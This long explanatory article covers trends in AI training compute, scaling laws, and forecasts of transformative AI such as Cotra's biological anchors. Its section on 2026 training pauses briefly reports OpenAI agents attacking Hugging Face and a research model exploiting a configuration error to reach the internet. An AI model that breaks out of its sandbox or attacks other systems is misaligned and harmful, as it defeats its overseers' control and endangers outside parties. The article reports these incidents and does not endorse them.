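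Sevilla and colleagues studied 123 systems, compared with the 15 that Amodei and Hernandez had used, and offered an explanation for the fast early rate. The training compute of ordinary systems had doubled every 5.7 months since 2010. In late 2015 a few companies began training far larger systems, whose compute doubled only every 9.9 months. Fitting a single line through both groups makes the one-time jump between them look like rapid growth. The explanation is plausible, but Sevilla and colleagues chose the systems in the large group by intuition, justified the choice afterwards, and said they were not confident in the division.

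### Estimating the computation for a language model

Language models allow a much simpler estimate. Developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. Each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. Learning triples the work, as it did for AlexNet:

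training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens:

- training compute: 6 × (175 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (300 × 10<sup>9</sup>) = 3.15 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP
- speed of one H100 at 40 percent of its advertised 16-bit speed: about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s
- time on 1,000 H100s: about nine days
- rent at $2 to $3 an hour for each chip: $440,000 to $660,000

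Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. Developers also use more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. The formula leaves out the computation needed to generate these attempts.

### What scaling laws predict

Developers pay for larger training runs partly because they can predict how much the model's error will fall. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a widely used scaling law in 2022. With *N* for parameters and *D* for tokens, it is

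error = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7 / *D*<sup>0.28</sup>

The model gives every possible next token a probability. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. The constant 1.69 is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

For GPT-3 the equation gives an error of 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00, so the model typically assigns the right token a probability of 13.5 percent (*e*<sup>−2.00</sup>). With ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens, the error falls to 1.85 and the probability rises to 15.7 percent. This takes 100 times as much computation and removes about half of the reducible error.

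The equation does not predict what the model will be able to do, so developers have to test it on tasks. An improvement from 13.5 to 15.7 percent might come from slightly better guesses at common phrases or from correct answers to sums. The average error would be the same in both cases, but the model could do arithmetic only in the second.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the equation to models smaller than GPT-3, so using it to predict the error of the largest models of 2026 is a long extrapolation. The prediction also depends on developers finding ten times as much text of similar quality.

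### Growth since 2020

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computation used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90 percent interval for annual growth is 4 to 6 times.

In 2024 Epoch AI checked an earlier version of the trend by projecting forward from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Growth of 4 times a year gives 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and growth of 5 times a year gives 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, while Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. But those growth rates came from data that included GPT-4. Using only systems released up to mid-2020, a forecaster would have found growth of between 3.2 and 6.9 times a year, depending on which systems were included. Those rates would have projected between about 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a ninefold range that contains the estimate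 and is quite good for a forecast nearly three years ahead.

There is much less evidence for the most recent growth. In July 2026, the largest training run listed by Epoch AI was still Grok 4's, from July 2025, which used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The record grew by a factor of 4.2 a year between GPT-3 and Grok 4, slightly below the headline fivefold rate. Developers of the closed frontier models of 2026 keep their training compute secret, so only informal guesses are available. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges limited data on closed models after early 2025. The fivefold rate is well supported until about that time, but applying it to 2026 is an extrapolation.

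Some of the older estimates are also weak. Epoch AI rates its figure for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as low-precision because it inferred the computation from the model's benchmark scores. Using such a figure to show that more computation leads to better scores would be circular.

Spending gives indirect evidence that growth has continued. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's spending on computing is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Those totals include the cost of serving customers. Even within research budgets, final training runs used less than half of the computing at the three companies that Epoch AI examined. A company can therefore spend more while its final runs shrink, as happened when OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5.

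### How much of the growth comes from better chips

If training compute grows 5 times a year and the computing speed that a dollar buys grows 1.49 times, the other causes must supply a factor of 5 / 1.49, or about 3.4. Growth factors multiply, so their shares add up to 100 percent only after conversion to logarithms:

share from better chips = log(1.49) / log(5) = 0.25

Part of the remaining three quarters comes from longer training runs. Epoch AI finds that training time for the largest language models has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020, which leaves a factor of 2.4 for spending on chips:

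| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| More speed per dollar | 1.49 | 25% |
| Longer training runs | 1.4 | 21% |
| More money spent on chips | 2.4 | 54% |
| All three | 5.0 | 100% |

The split assumes that the rate for chips, which is based on sales between 2023 and 2025, also applies to 2020 to 2022, and that developers of the largest models got the same value for money as other buyers. The extremes of Epoch AI's intervals for both rates give a range of 17 to 37 percent for the share from better chips.

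It also assumes that developers kept using the same fraction of a chip's speed and the same numerical precision. Epoch AI found that the fraction rose by about 10 percent a year for the few models with data. Precision matters because training compute counts operations of any precision equally, while the 1.49 figure adjusts for the number of bits. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can perform twice as many operations on the same chips, but the gain wrongly appears in the table as growth in spending. One such switch in five years would raise the share from better chips to about a third.

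Cost data give a rough check on the estimate that cheaper computation supplied a quarter of the growth in training computation. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with an interval of 2.0 to 3.1. They spread the price of the chips over the chips' useful life, so a longer run costs more. Epoch AI estimated that computation grew by a factor of 4.2 a year after 2018. These rates imply that cheaper computation supplied 39 percent of the growth, or between 21 and 52 percent over the interval for cost. A quarter is within that range but near the bottom.

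Epoch AI has also made its own breakdown of the growth since 2018. Faster chips contributed a factor of 1.41 a year, larger numbers of chips 1.69 and longer training 1.53. Faster chips again account for about a quarter of the growth, but Epoch AI counts a chip's speed regardless of its price. A chip that is twice as fast at twice the price therefore counts as progress in its breakdown but makes no difference in the table above.

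These splits divide up past growth, but they don't show what would have happened if chips had stopped improving. Cheaper computation makes more uses worthwhile, which may be one reason budgets grew. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes this as a Jevons paradox, in which a lower price increases use so much that total spending rises. Budgets probably also grew because larger models worked better and attracted customers. If chips had not improved, training compute might have lost much more than a quarter of its growth, because fewer large runs would have been worth paying for. It might also have lost less than a quarter, if companies had spent more to keep up with one another.

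### Capital

The table suggests that growth could slow considerably even if chips keep improving on trend. The first source of growth to end will probably be the lengthening of training runs. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense and expects the largest models to reach that length around 2027. Growth would then drop from 5 to about 3.6 times a year unless developers bought more chips to compensate.

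Carey's objection still applies to the cost of training, but the dates are later. At 2026 rental prices, a training run the size of Grok 4's would cost between $0.7 billion and $1.1 billion on H100s working at 40 percent of their 16-bit speed. *Trends in AI* puts the growth in training costs at 3.5 times a year. At that rate, costs would rise from $1 billion in mid-2025 to pass Carey's $20 billion around the end of 2027 and his $200 billion in 2029.

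The companies that build data centres face a similar limit. Epoch AI estimates that total investment in AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3 percent of US output. Anthropic and OpenAI have been able to grow faster than the industry because they started with a small share, 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025. If their computing quadruples each year while the world's triples, that share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent in five. Their growth would then have to slow to the industry's rate unless the industry sped up.

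Faster growth would be extremely expensive. If chips improve by a factor of 1.49 each year, buyers must multiply their spending by 2.7 annually to quadruple the amount of new computing each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, they would need to spend $19 trillion in 2030, more than half of current US output. Epoch AI considers this possible only if AI greatly accelerates the economy. It doesn't expect a sudden stop, though, since even constant spending would keep adding chips for years.

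In the short run, money may be easier to find than these totals suggest. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic's suppliers and landlords borrowed nearly $50 billion for equipment and buildings that Anthropic will rent. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the project. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guaranteed $30 billion of the $34.5 billion borrowed for them. Lenders provided the other $4.5 billion without a guarantee but charged 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent on most of the guaranteed debt.

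That is good evidence that lack of cash did not stop Anthropic in 2026, but weaker evidence about later years, because lenders relied heavily on guarantees from larger companies, which have limits too. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports a June projection that investment by five of the largest technology companies would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

### Electricity, chips and memory

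If training compute grows by a factor of 5 and training runs get 1.4 times longer each year, computing speed must grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. Even with chips becoming 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, the power supply must grow by a factor of about 2.6 a year. At that rate, the equivalent of a run that needs 100 megawatts today would need roughly 1.7 gigawatts in three years.

OpenAI has kept up with that pace so far, roughly tripling its data-centre capacity each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. It forecasts a "low double-digit" number for 2027, and Epoch AI calculates that reaching 12 gigawatts would require capacity to grow 2.5-fold a year. Such plans are hard to change quickly, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Training compute would grow 25-fold in that time if it continued to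 grow fivefold a year.

Computing capacity at the largest data centres is growing more slowly than training compute. Epoch AI found that the record for a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, a 3.3-fold increase each year. The current leader, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028, an increase of only about 2.2-fold a year, though another site may overtake it first. Developers can also spread one training run over several sites.

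Chip production is growing more slowly still. *Trends in AI* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. According to a headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, production in 2025 was limited by memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins memory and processor in one unit), not by the processors themselves. Memory prices have since risen steeply, which suggests that the shortage continued. Supply can still jump. The computing power of the Google AI chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

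World production of AI chips is not yet close to limiting a single training run. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 16 million H100s. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, they could together have done the computation used to train Grok 4 in less than a day. Developers are limited by how much of that capacity they can afford, connect and spare from serving customers.

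### Training pauses in 2026

Developers don't always use the hardware they have. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it planned to release. In July its AI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI had early evidence that its next model might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it tested safeguards on smaller runs. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

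OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company strengthened its defences during the pause and resumed training on 1 October. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

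The pauses of 2026 were too short to affect the trend much. At growth of 5 times a year, losing 25 days leaves training compute about 10 percent below trend, too small a difference to detect in estimates that can be wrong by a factor of two. A six-month pause would leave training compute at less than half of its trend value. The 2026 pauses matter as evidence because no shortage of money or chips caused them. OpenAI had the hardware and chose not to use it for training, which a forecaster could not have predicted from prices or budgets. Safety measures also use compute, and OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the inference compute it covers.

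## Forecasts based on the computation needed to train a human-level system

Forecasts based on the brain's speed leave out the computation needed for training. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* estimated when a developer could afford to train a human-level system. Open Philanthropy had asked her when human-level AI would arrive, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Her report became the standard example of a forecast based on training compute.

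"TAI" is transformative AI. Cotra asked in which year an AI project might be able to afford to train a "transformative model", meaning one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI, which published a visual summary of the report, divides the problem into two parts:

- How much computation would the training take with the algorithms of 2020?
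- When will somebody be able to pay for it?

Extending past trends can answer only the question about payment.

### The six anchors

Cotra treated the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation went into "training" it. That question has several reasonable answers, which she called anchors. She gave each one a weight according to how plausible she found it:

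| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain growing up, from birth to age 32 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized neural network, feedback within minutes | 10<sup>32</sup> | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
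| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback after weeks or years | 10<sup>37</sup> | 20% |
| Evolution | Every nervous system since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

She assigned the remaining 10 percent probability to all six anchors being far too low. The medium-horizon anchor is about 100 billion times the roughly 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP used to train GPT-3.

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra took 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, a figure she used for the brain in several of her calculations, and multiplied it by 32 years, or about a billion seconds. This gives 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. She set the median a thousand times higher because engineers rarely match nature's efficiency at a first attempt, and because at the lower figure existing programs, such as the game-playing AlphaStar, would have had a good chance of being transformative already.

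For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that 10<sup>21</sup> animals were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode worm. If nervous systems have existed for roughly 500 million years, her total implies about 6,000 FLOP/s per animal. The total covers only the animals' neurons. Repeating evolution on a computer would also require simulating their environment, which could take much more computation.

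The three neural-network anchors carry most of the weight, 65 percent in all. They rest on a formula:

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × effective horizon × number of data points

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which for reading is three or four words. The effective horizon is the amount of experience, in subjective seconds, needed to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. This horizon may be only as long as a sentence for a model that answers true-or-false questions about that sentence, but it could be years for a model that runs a company. Cotra used scaling laws to estimate the number of data points from the number of parameters.

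Some illustrative values show how the short-horizon figure arises. Take a brain speed of 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, a horizon of 30 seconds and 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> data points:

10<sup>16</sup> × 30 × (3 × 10<sup>14</sup>) ≈ 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP

Cotra considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds (about 32 years) and called the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty. The genome anchor uses the same formula with far fewer parameters, but always with a long horizon, because evolutionary feedback on a genome is slow.

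The cumulative weight, counted from the smallest anchor to the largest, passes 50 percent within the medium-horizon anchor. The forecast's central date therefore depends mostly on when developers can afford about 10<sup>34</sup> to 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP.

### From required computation to a date

Cotra expected three trends to close the gap:

affordable effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain since 2020

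Her assumptions were:

- **Spending:** about $1 billion on the largest training run in 2025, then doubling every two years up to 1 percent of the output of the largest economy.
- **Hardware:** the price of computation halves every 2.5 years and levels off after a millionfold fall.
- **Algorithms:** the computation needed for a fixed result halves every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.

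To work out a date for the medium-horizon anchor, take 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per dollar in 2025, roughly the useful work that a rented H100 delivers, and a halving time of 2.5 years for algorithms:

- algorithmic gain from 2020 to 2025: 2 × 2 = 4
- affordable effective compute in 2025: 10<sup>9</sup> × (5 × 10<sup>17</sup>) × 4 = 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP
- yearly growth: 1.41 × 1.32 × 1.32 = 2.46
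- years to wait: log(3 × 10<sup>34</sup> / 2 × 10<sup>27</sup>) / log(2.46) = 18.4

That gives a date of 2043. By then the largest training run would cost $580 billion, nearly twice Cotra's spending limit of $300 billion (about 1 percent of US output). Holding spending at that limit moves the date to 2044.

Cotra's full model gave a later date than this single anchor because it includes the larger anchors and a 10 percent chance that none of them is large enough. The probability that a developer could afford the training was 8 percent before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid false precision. She thought the model's probabilities were too high for the near future, because it left out obstacles such as regulation, and too low for the distant future, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

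In 2020 that was an early date for a formal model. Epoch AI later compared the model with four others, whose medians were either 2064 or later than 2100.

In August 2022, Cotra brought her median estimate for transformative AI forward by a decade, to about 2040 (Cotra 2022, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*). She gave it a 15 percent chance of arriving by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. Her reasons, none of which concerned hardware prices, were that she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, given more weight to training with short horizons, and seen faster progress than she had expected.

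### The assumed trends and the record to 2026

Cotra's assumption that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years has held up well. It implies 32 percent more computation per dollar each year, and Epoch AI's estimates for AI chips range from 30 to 49 percent. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* called the hardware forecast too optimistic and predicted slower progress over the next 50 years. Five years of data can't settle a 50-year forecast, but so far Cotra's assumption has been, if anything, too pessimistic.

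She was also close on the cost of the largest training run in 2025. Grok 4's would cost roughly $1 billion at 2026 rental prices. Her forecast was much better than the alternatives. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares her inputs with the answers of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. A run the size of GPT-4's, which OpenAI finished before 2024, costs about $40 million even at the 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per dollar used above.

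Cotra expected spending to grow by only 41 percent a year after 2025. Training costs had been growing about 3.5-fold a year, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's total spending on computing is still at least tripling each year, so her rate already looks too low.

Cotra's largest error was in estimating algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, says she assumed an improvement of 30 percent a year, when the actual rate was 200 percent, a threefold gain each year. She had relied mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, in which the computation needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition halved every 16 months. She assumed a longer halving time because researchers could not work directly on the efficiency of training a transformative model, as they had on the image recognition score. She warned that she had spent less time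 on this part than on any other.

The next table repeats the calculation for the medium-horizon anchor with different rates. The faster spending rate comes from the retrospective's figure of 3.6-fold yearly growth in physical computation, and all rows keep Cotra's spending limit:

| Assumptions | Algorithmic gain by 2025 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates | 4 | 2044 |
| Faster spending only | 4 | 2044 |
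| Algorithms at the measured 16-month halving time | 13 | 2038 |
| Algorithms improving threefold a year | 243 | 2032 |
| Threefold algorithms and faster spending | 243 | 2030 |

Faster growth in spending does not change the forecast by itself, because developers reach the spending limit sooner and then have to wait for better chips and algorithms. Algorithms matter most because their gains have been accumulating since 2020. By 2025, a threefold gain each year had made each FLOP 60 times as effective as Cotra's rate implied.

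John Crox did a similar calculation in 2025 with a later version of the model, replacing its growth rates with Epoch AI's, and got a date of 2030, according to the retrospective. The two results agree mostly because they share inputs. Both assume that the threefold rate is correct, applies to the abilities a transformative model would need, and will continue.

### Objections and replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, rejected the method altogether. He argued that brains and computers work so differently that the amount of computation a brain uses is almost no evidence of how much a computer would need. He also expected a new approach to make the calculation irrelevant before 2050. Astral Codex Ten replies that no such approach had appeared by 2026 and that measured progress had stayed smooth. Yudkowsky's expectation that AI would arrive earlier than Cotra's median still held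 up better than his argument.

The anchors constrain the answer less than the report's detail suggests. They run from 10<sup>28</sup> to 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, and the date depends on weights Cotra chose by judgement. According to the retrospective, keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result, because the high and low anchors cancel out. A simple guess of 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP would have given about the same date.

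The range of anchors matters less when growth is fast. Going from the smallest anchor to the largest takes 33 years at Cotra's growth rate, before any limit on spending, but less than 13 years at the 10.8-fold yearly growth in the last row of the table.

The anchors can also be tested as training runs pass them, starting with the lowest. If algorithms have improved threefold a year, Grok 4 used about 1.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> effective FLOP, 12 times the median of the lifetime anchor. Grok 4 did not cause a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, so that anchor is probably too low. At the same growth rate, developers would pass the short-horizon anchor in about 2028.

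Astral Codex Ten argues that the short-horizon anchor has already failed. METR's tests show AI systems completing tasks that take people hours, and these systems have not transformed the economy, so a horizon of seconds can't be enough to do so. But METR measures how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's horizon is how much experience a model needs before training can correct it. Developers train language models largely to predict one token at a time, which is a very short horizon in her sense. If anything, these models' ability to do hours of work is evidence that short-horizon training produces more capable models than Cotra assumed in 2020.

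The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the whole model amounted to little more than the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper, developers can eventually afford any of the anchors, however absurd. The objection is strong against Cotra's original forecast. If chips had stopped improving in 2025, the date for the medium-horizon anchor would move from 2044 to 2064 under its other assumptions. With faster growth in spending and faster algorithmic progress, the date would move only from 2030 to 2031. At those faster rates, a forecast of transformative AI within five years relies very little on cheaper hardware.

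Critics have also complained that the model's wide range of dates conceals how much is unknown. Cotra gave a broad probability distribution for the computation required, but single values for the three trends. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that the final result therefore leaves out uncertainty about these trends, and the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn called the model overconfident for the same reason. They were right, since plausible rates of algorithmic progress alone move the date by 12 years (see table), and the original model gave a probability of less than 10 percent to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

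When Cotra released the draft, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux" and that she had concentrated on the structure. In *["Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines]*, Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but defended the method as a way to set bounds on when transformative AI will arrive. This defence supports the claim that it is more likely than not to arrive this century, which holds even if the inputs change a lot. The defence is weaker for the early end of the range, where the probabilities now look much too low.

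### The case for less than 1 percent by 2043

A similar hardware trend can support the opposite conclusion. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimated the chance at 0.4 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote it for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the probability between about 10 and 45 percent. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at a drug company, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI who had studied possible replacements for the silicon transistor.

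They required AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for at most $25 an hour, and that companies have deployed on a large scale. They listed ten conditions and estimated the probability of each one, assuming that the ones before it had been met:

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns skills faster than people do | 40% |
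| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in quantity | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not lead people to slow down | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Economic depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
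| All ten | 0.4% |

They expected computation per dollar to improve by about 27 percent a year, or 38-fold over 15 years, which is close to Cotra's 32 percent a year. Their estimate of the computation needed for training, 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP, was also closer to hers than their conclusion suggests. That range includes her short-horizon, medium-horizon and genome anchors.

The disagreement about computation is over how much the system needs to run. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the brain at 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Cotra's figure. They multiplied the usual estimates by about 1,000 because real neurons are more complicated than the units in a neural network, and by another 100 because a neuron computes continuously, even when it isn't firing. The result is near the top of Carlsmith's range.

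With an H100 rented in bulk for $2.50 an hour and doing 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations per second, a dollar an hour buys 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s. The cost of one human equivalent then depends almost entirely on the brain estimate:

| FLOP/s per human equivalent | Cost per hour in 2023 |
|---|---|
| 10<sup>15</sup> (probably enough, according to Carlsmith) | $2.50 |
| 10<sup>16</sup> (Cotra) | $25 |
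| 10<sup>20</sup> (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, low) | $250,000 |
| 10<sup>21</sup> (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, high) | $2.5 million |

By Cotra's estimate, hardware had already met the $25 target in 2023. The other estimate required costs to fall by a factor of up to 100,000, but better chips would cut them by a factor of less than 1,000.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders spread their probability evenly over ten possible computation requirements for AI, from 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s or less to 10<sup>25</sup> or more, rather than assuming that it must use as much as the brain. They combined these with five possible rates of hardware progress and got a 16 percent chance that AI would be affordable. The grid of combinations is coarse, and several come to almost exactly $25 an hour, which they rounded up to $30 and counted as too expensive. Counting these as affordable would raise the estimate to about 25 percent.

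### Checking the premises against 2026

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's hardware premise still looks reasonable. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, has 2.3 times the performance per dollar of the H100, from 2022, an increase of about 32 percent a year. Epoch AI's fitted rate of 49 percent a year would give a 400-fold improvement over 15 years, ten times what Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected, but it is based on only three years of data. Renting an H100 in 2026 costs between $2 and $3 an hour, which matches the price they assumed.

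The figure of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s per worker looks much too high for work done on a computer. At two operations per parameter, even a language model that used ten trillion parameters for every token and wrote 100 tokens a second would need only

2 × 10<sup>13</sup> × 100 = 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s

or about $5 an hour. Reading long documents and trying several answers at once would add to that, though hardly by a factor of 50,000. The AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 16 million H100s, enough for between 16 and 160 workers if each needed 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. Those chips were already helping millions of people with programming and writing.

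Current systems can't do everything a person can, so we can't infer from their low running costs how much computation a complete replacement would need. But these systems do show that a large amount of skilled work needs far less computation than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders attributed to the brain. Both forecasters had allowed for this, and were almost certain that if cheap human-level AI existed by 2043, it would be because it needed much less computation than a brain.

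Their estimate for learning also looks too low for many office jobs. They worried that AI might need decades of step-by-step practice, as people do, since an AI chef can't bake a hundred soufflés in sequence faster than a human can. But developers now train models on a wide range of professional skills in months, from text and from practice on computers. The worry still applies to skills that require acting in the physical world and waiting for the result.

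Correcting these two premises still leaves the answer far below Cotra's. If the running-cost condition were certain, the total would rise from 0.4 to only 2.5 percent. If the probabilities for running cost and learning were both 80 percent, the total would be 4 percent. The rest of the difference comes from robots, chip production and five kinds of disaster or delay, which Cotra's question does not include. Both forecasts would be right if a developer could afford to train a transformative model in 2035 but the world still lacked enough robots in 2043.

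Multiplying many probabilities also tends to give a small number. Ten independent conditions with an 80 percent chance each have only an 11 percent chance of all coming true. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged this and argued that they had allowed for the connections between the steps. Their estimates of 60 percent for robots and 46 percent for chips are hard to defend on that basis. Both estimates assume that AI can already learn any job quickly and work for less than $25 an hour, and companies would have enormous incentives to use it to design robots and build chip factories. The estimates therefore seem low, although factories do take years to build.

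### Feedback from AI to investment and research

In Cotra's model, AI has no effect on its own development until the transformative model arrives. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) adds that effect. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, it simulates an economy that invests in software research, hardware research and larger training runs. Effective compute determines what share of human tasks AI can do. As that share rises, AI adds to the work of human researchers, which improves chips and algorithms and raises effective compute further. Investors also spend more once they see how much AI can do. Davidson's central assumption is that AI able to do every task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them. At the 2.46-fold annual growth implied by Cotra's rates, developers would take ten years to achieve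 that increase. In Davidson's model they take about three, according to Astral Codex Ten, and AI becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Adding feedback moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Correcting the algorithmic trend changed the date more, because the feedback is weak until AI can do a large share of the research. The model also assumes that today's approach to machine learning leads to AGI, and that no essential step in research is so slow to automate that it holds up the rest.

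GATE, a model that Epoch AI released in 2025, treats investment in AI as a decision instead of a trend. A single planner divides the whole economy's output each year between consumption, ordinary capital and AI to make people as well off as possible over the long run. Money for AI pays for chips and for research into better hardware and software, and the planner splits the chips between training models and running them as workers. Larger training runs let AI do more kinds of tasks, the extra workers raise output, and higher output funds more chips. People move to the tasks that AI can't yet do, and these increasingly limit growth. Because the planner foresees the gains from automation, it can invest far more than real companies do, since they face uncertainty, have to borrow, and capture only part of the benefit. GATE is therefore more useful for exploring how much AI investment could be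 worth under stated assumptions than for predicting how much investors will spend.

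## Separating better hardware from better algorithms

Forecasts based on training compute depend more on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress than on the price of chips. To measure that rate, researchers choose a level of performance and track how much computation developers need to reach it. For language models, the computation needed seems to fall by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The range is wide partly because the data are poor and partly because researchers define "the same performance" differently.

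### Measuring progress at fixed performance

In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to label 93 percent of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, correctly. By 2021 it cost $5, according to Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Two trends that they cite account for most of the fall:

- cheaper chips, with price-performance doubling every two years: 2<sup>2</sup> = 4 times
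- better algorithms, with the computation needed halving every nine months: 2<sup>48/9</sup> ≈ 40 times
- both together: 4 × 40 = 160 times
- actual fall in cost: at least 200 times

Someone who knew only the price of chips would have expected the training to cost about $250 in 2021.

Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If algorithms have become nine times as efficient since 2024, a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has used 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of effective compute, because the algorithms of 2024 would have needed that much to produce an equally good model. Nobody trains the model with the old algorithms to check, so researchers have to infer the result from smaller or older models, and most of their disagreement comes from how they do this.

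### Two statistical estimates

The best-known estimate for language models is from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, tested on the same few collections of text. They then modified the scaling law that relates a model's error to its parameters and training data, so that each parameter and each word of data counts for more every year, by a constant percentage. In their preferred version, the computation needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of 2.7 times a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3, and people usually round it to 3.

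To estimate the total gain from better algorithms between 2014 and 2023, Ho and colleagues used a slightly faster rate, a halving every 7.8 months, which was the median across the ten versions that predicted best. This gave a gain of about 22,000 times. Physical computation grew roughly a millionfold in the same period, so it accounted for 58 percent of the growth in effective compute on a log scale (log(10<sup>6</sup>) / log(2.2 × 10<sup>10</sup>)). The researchers were cautious about the 22,000 estimate because no pair of models in their data showed a gain of even 10,000 times.

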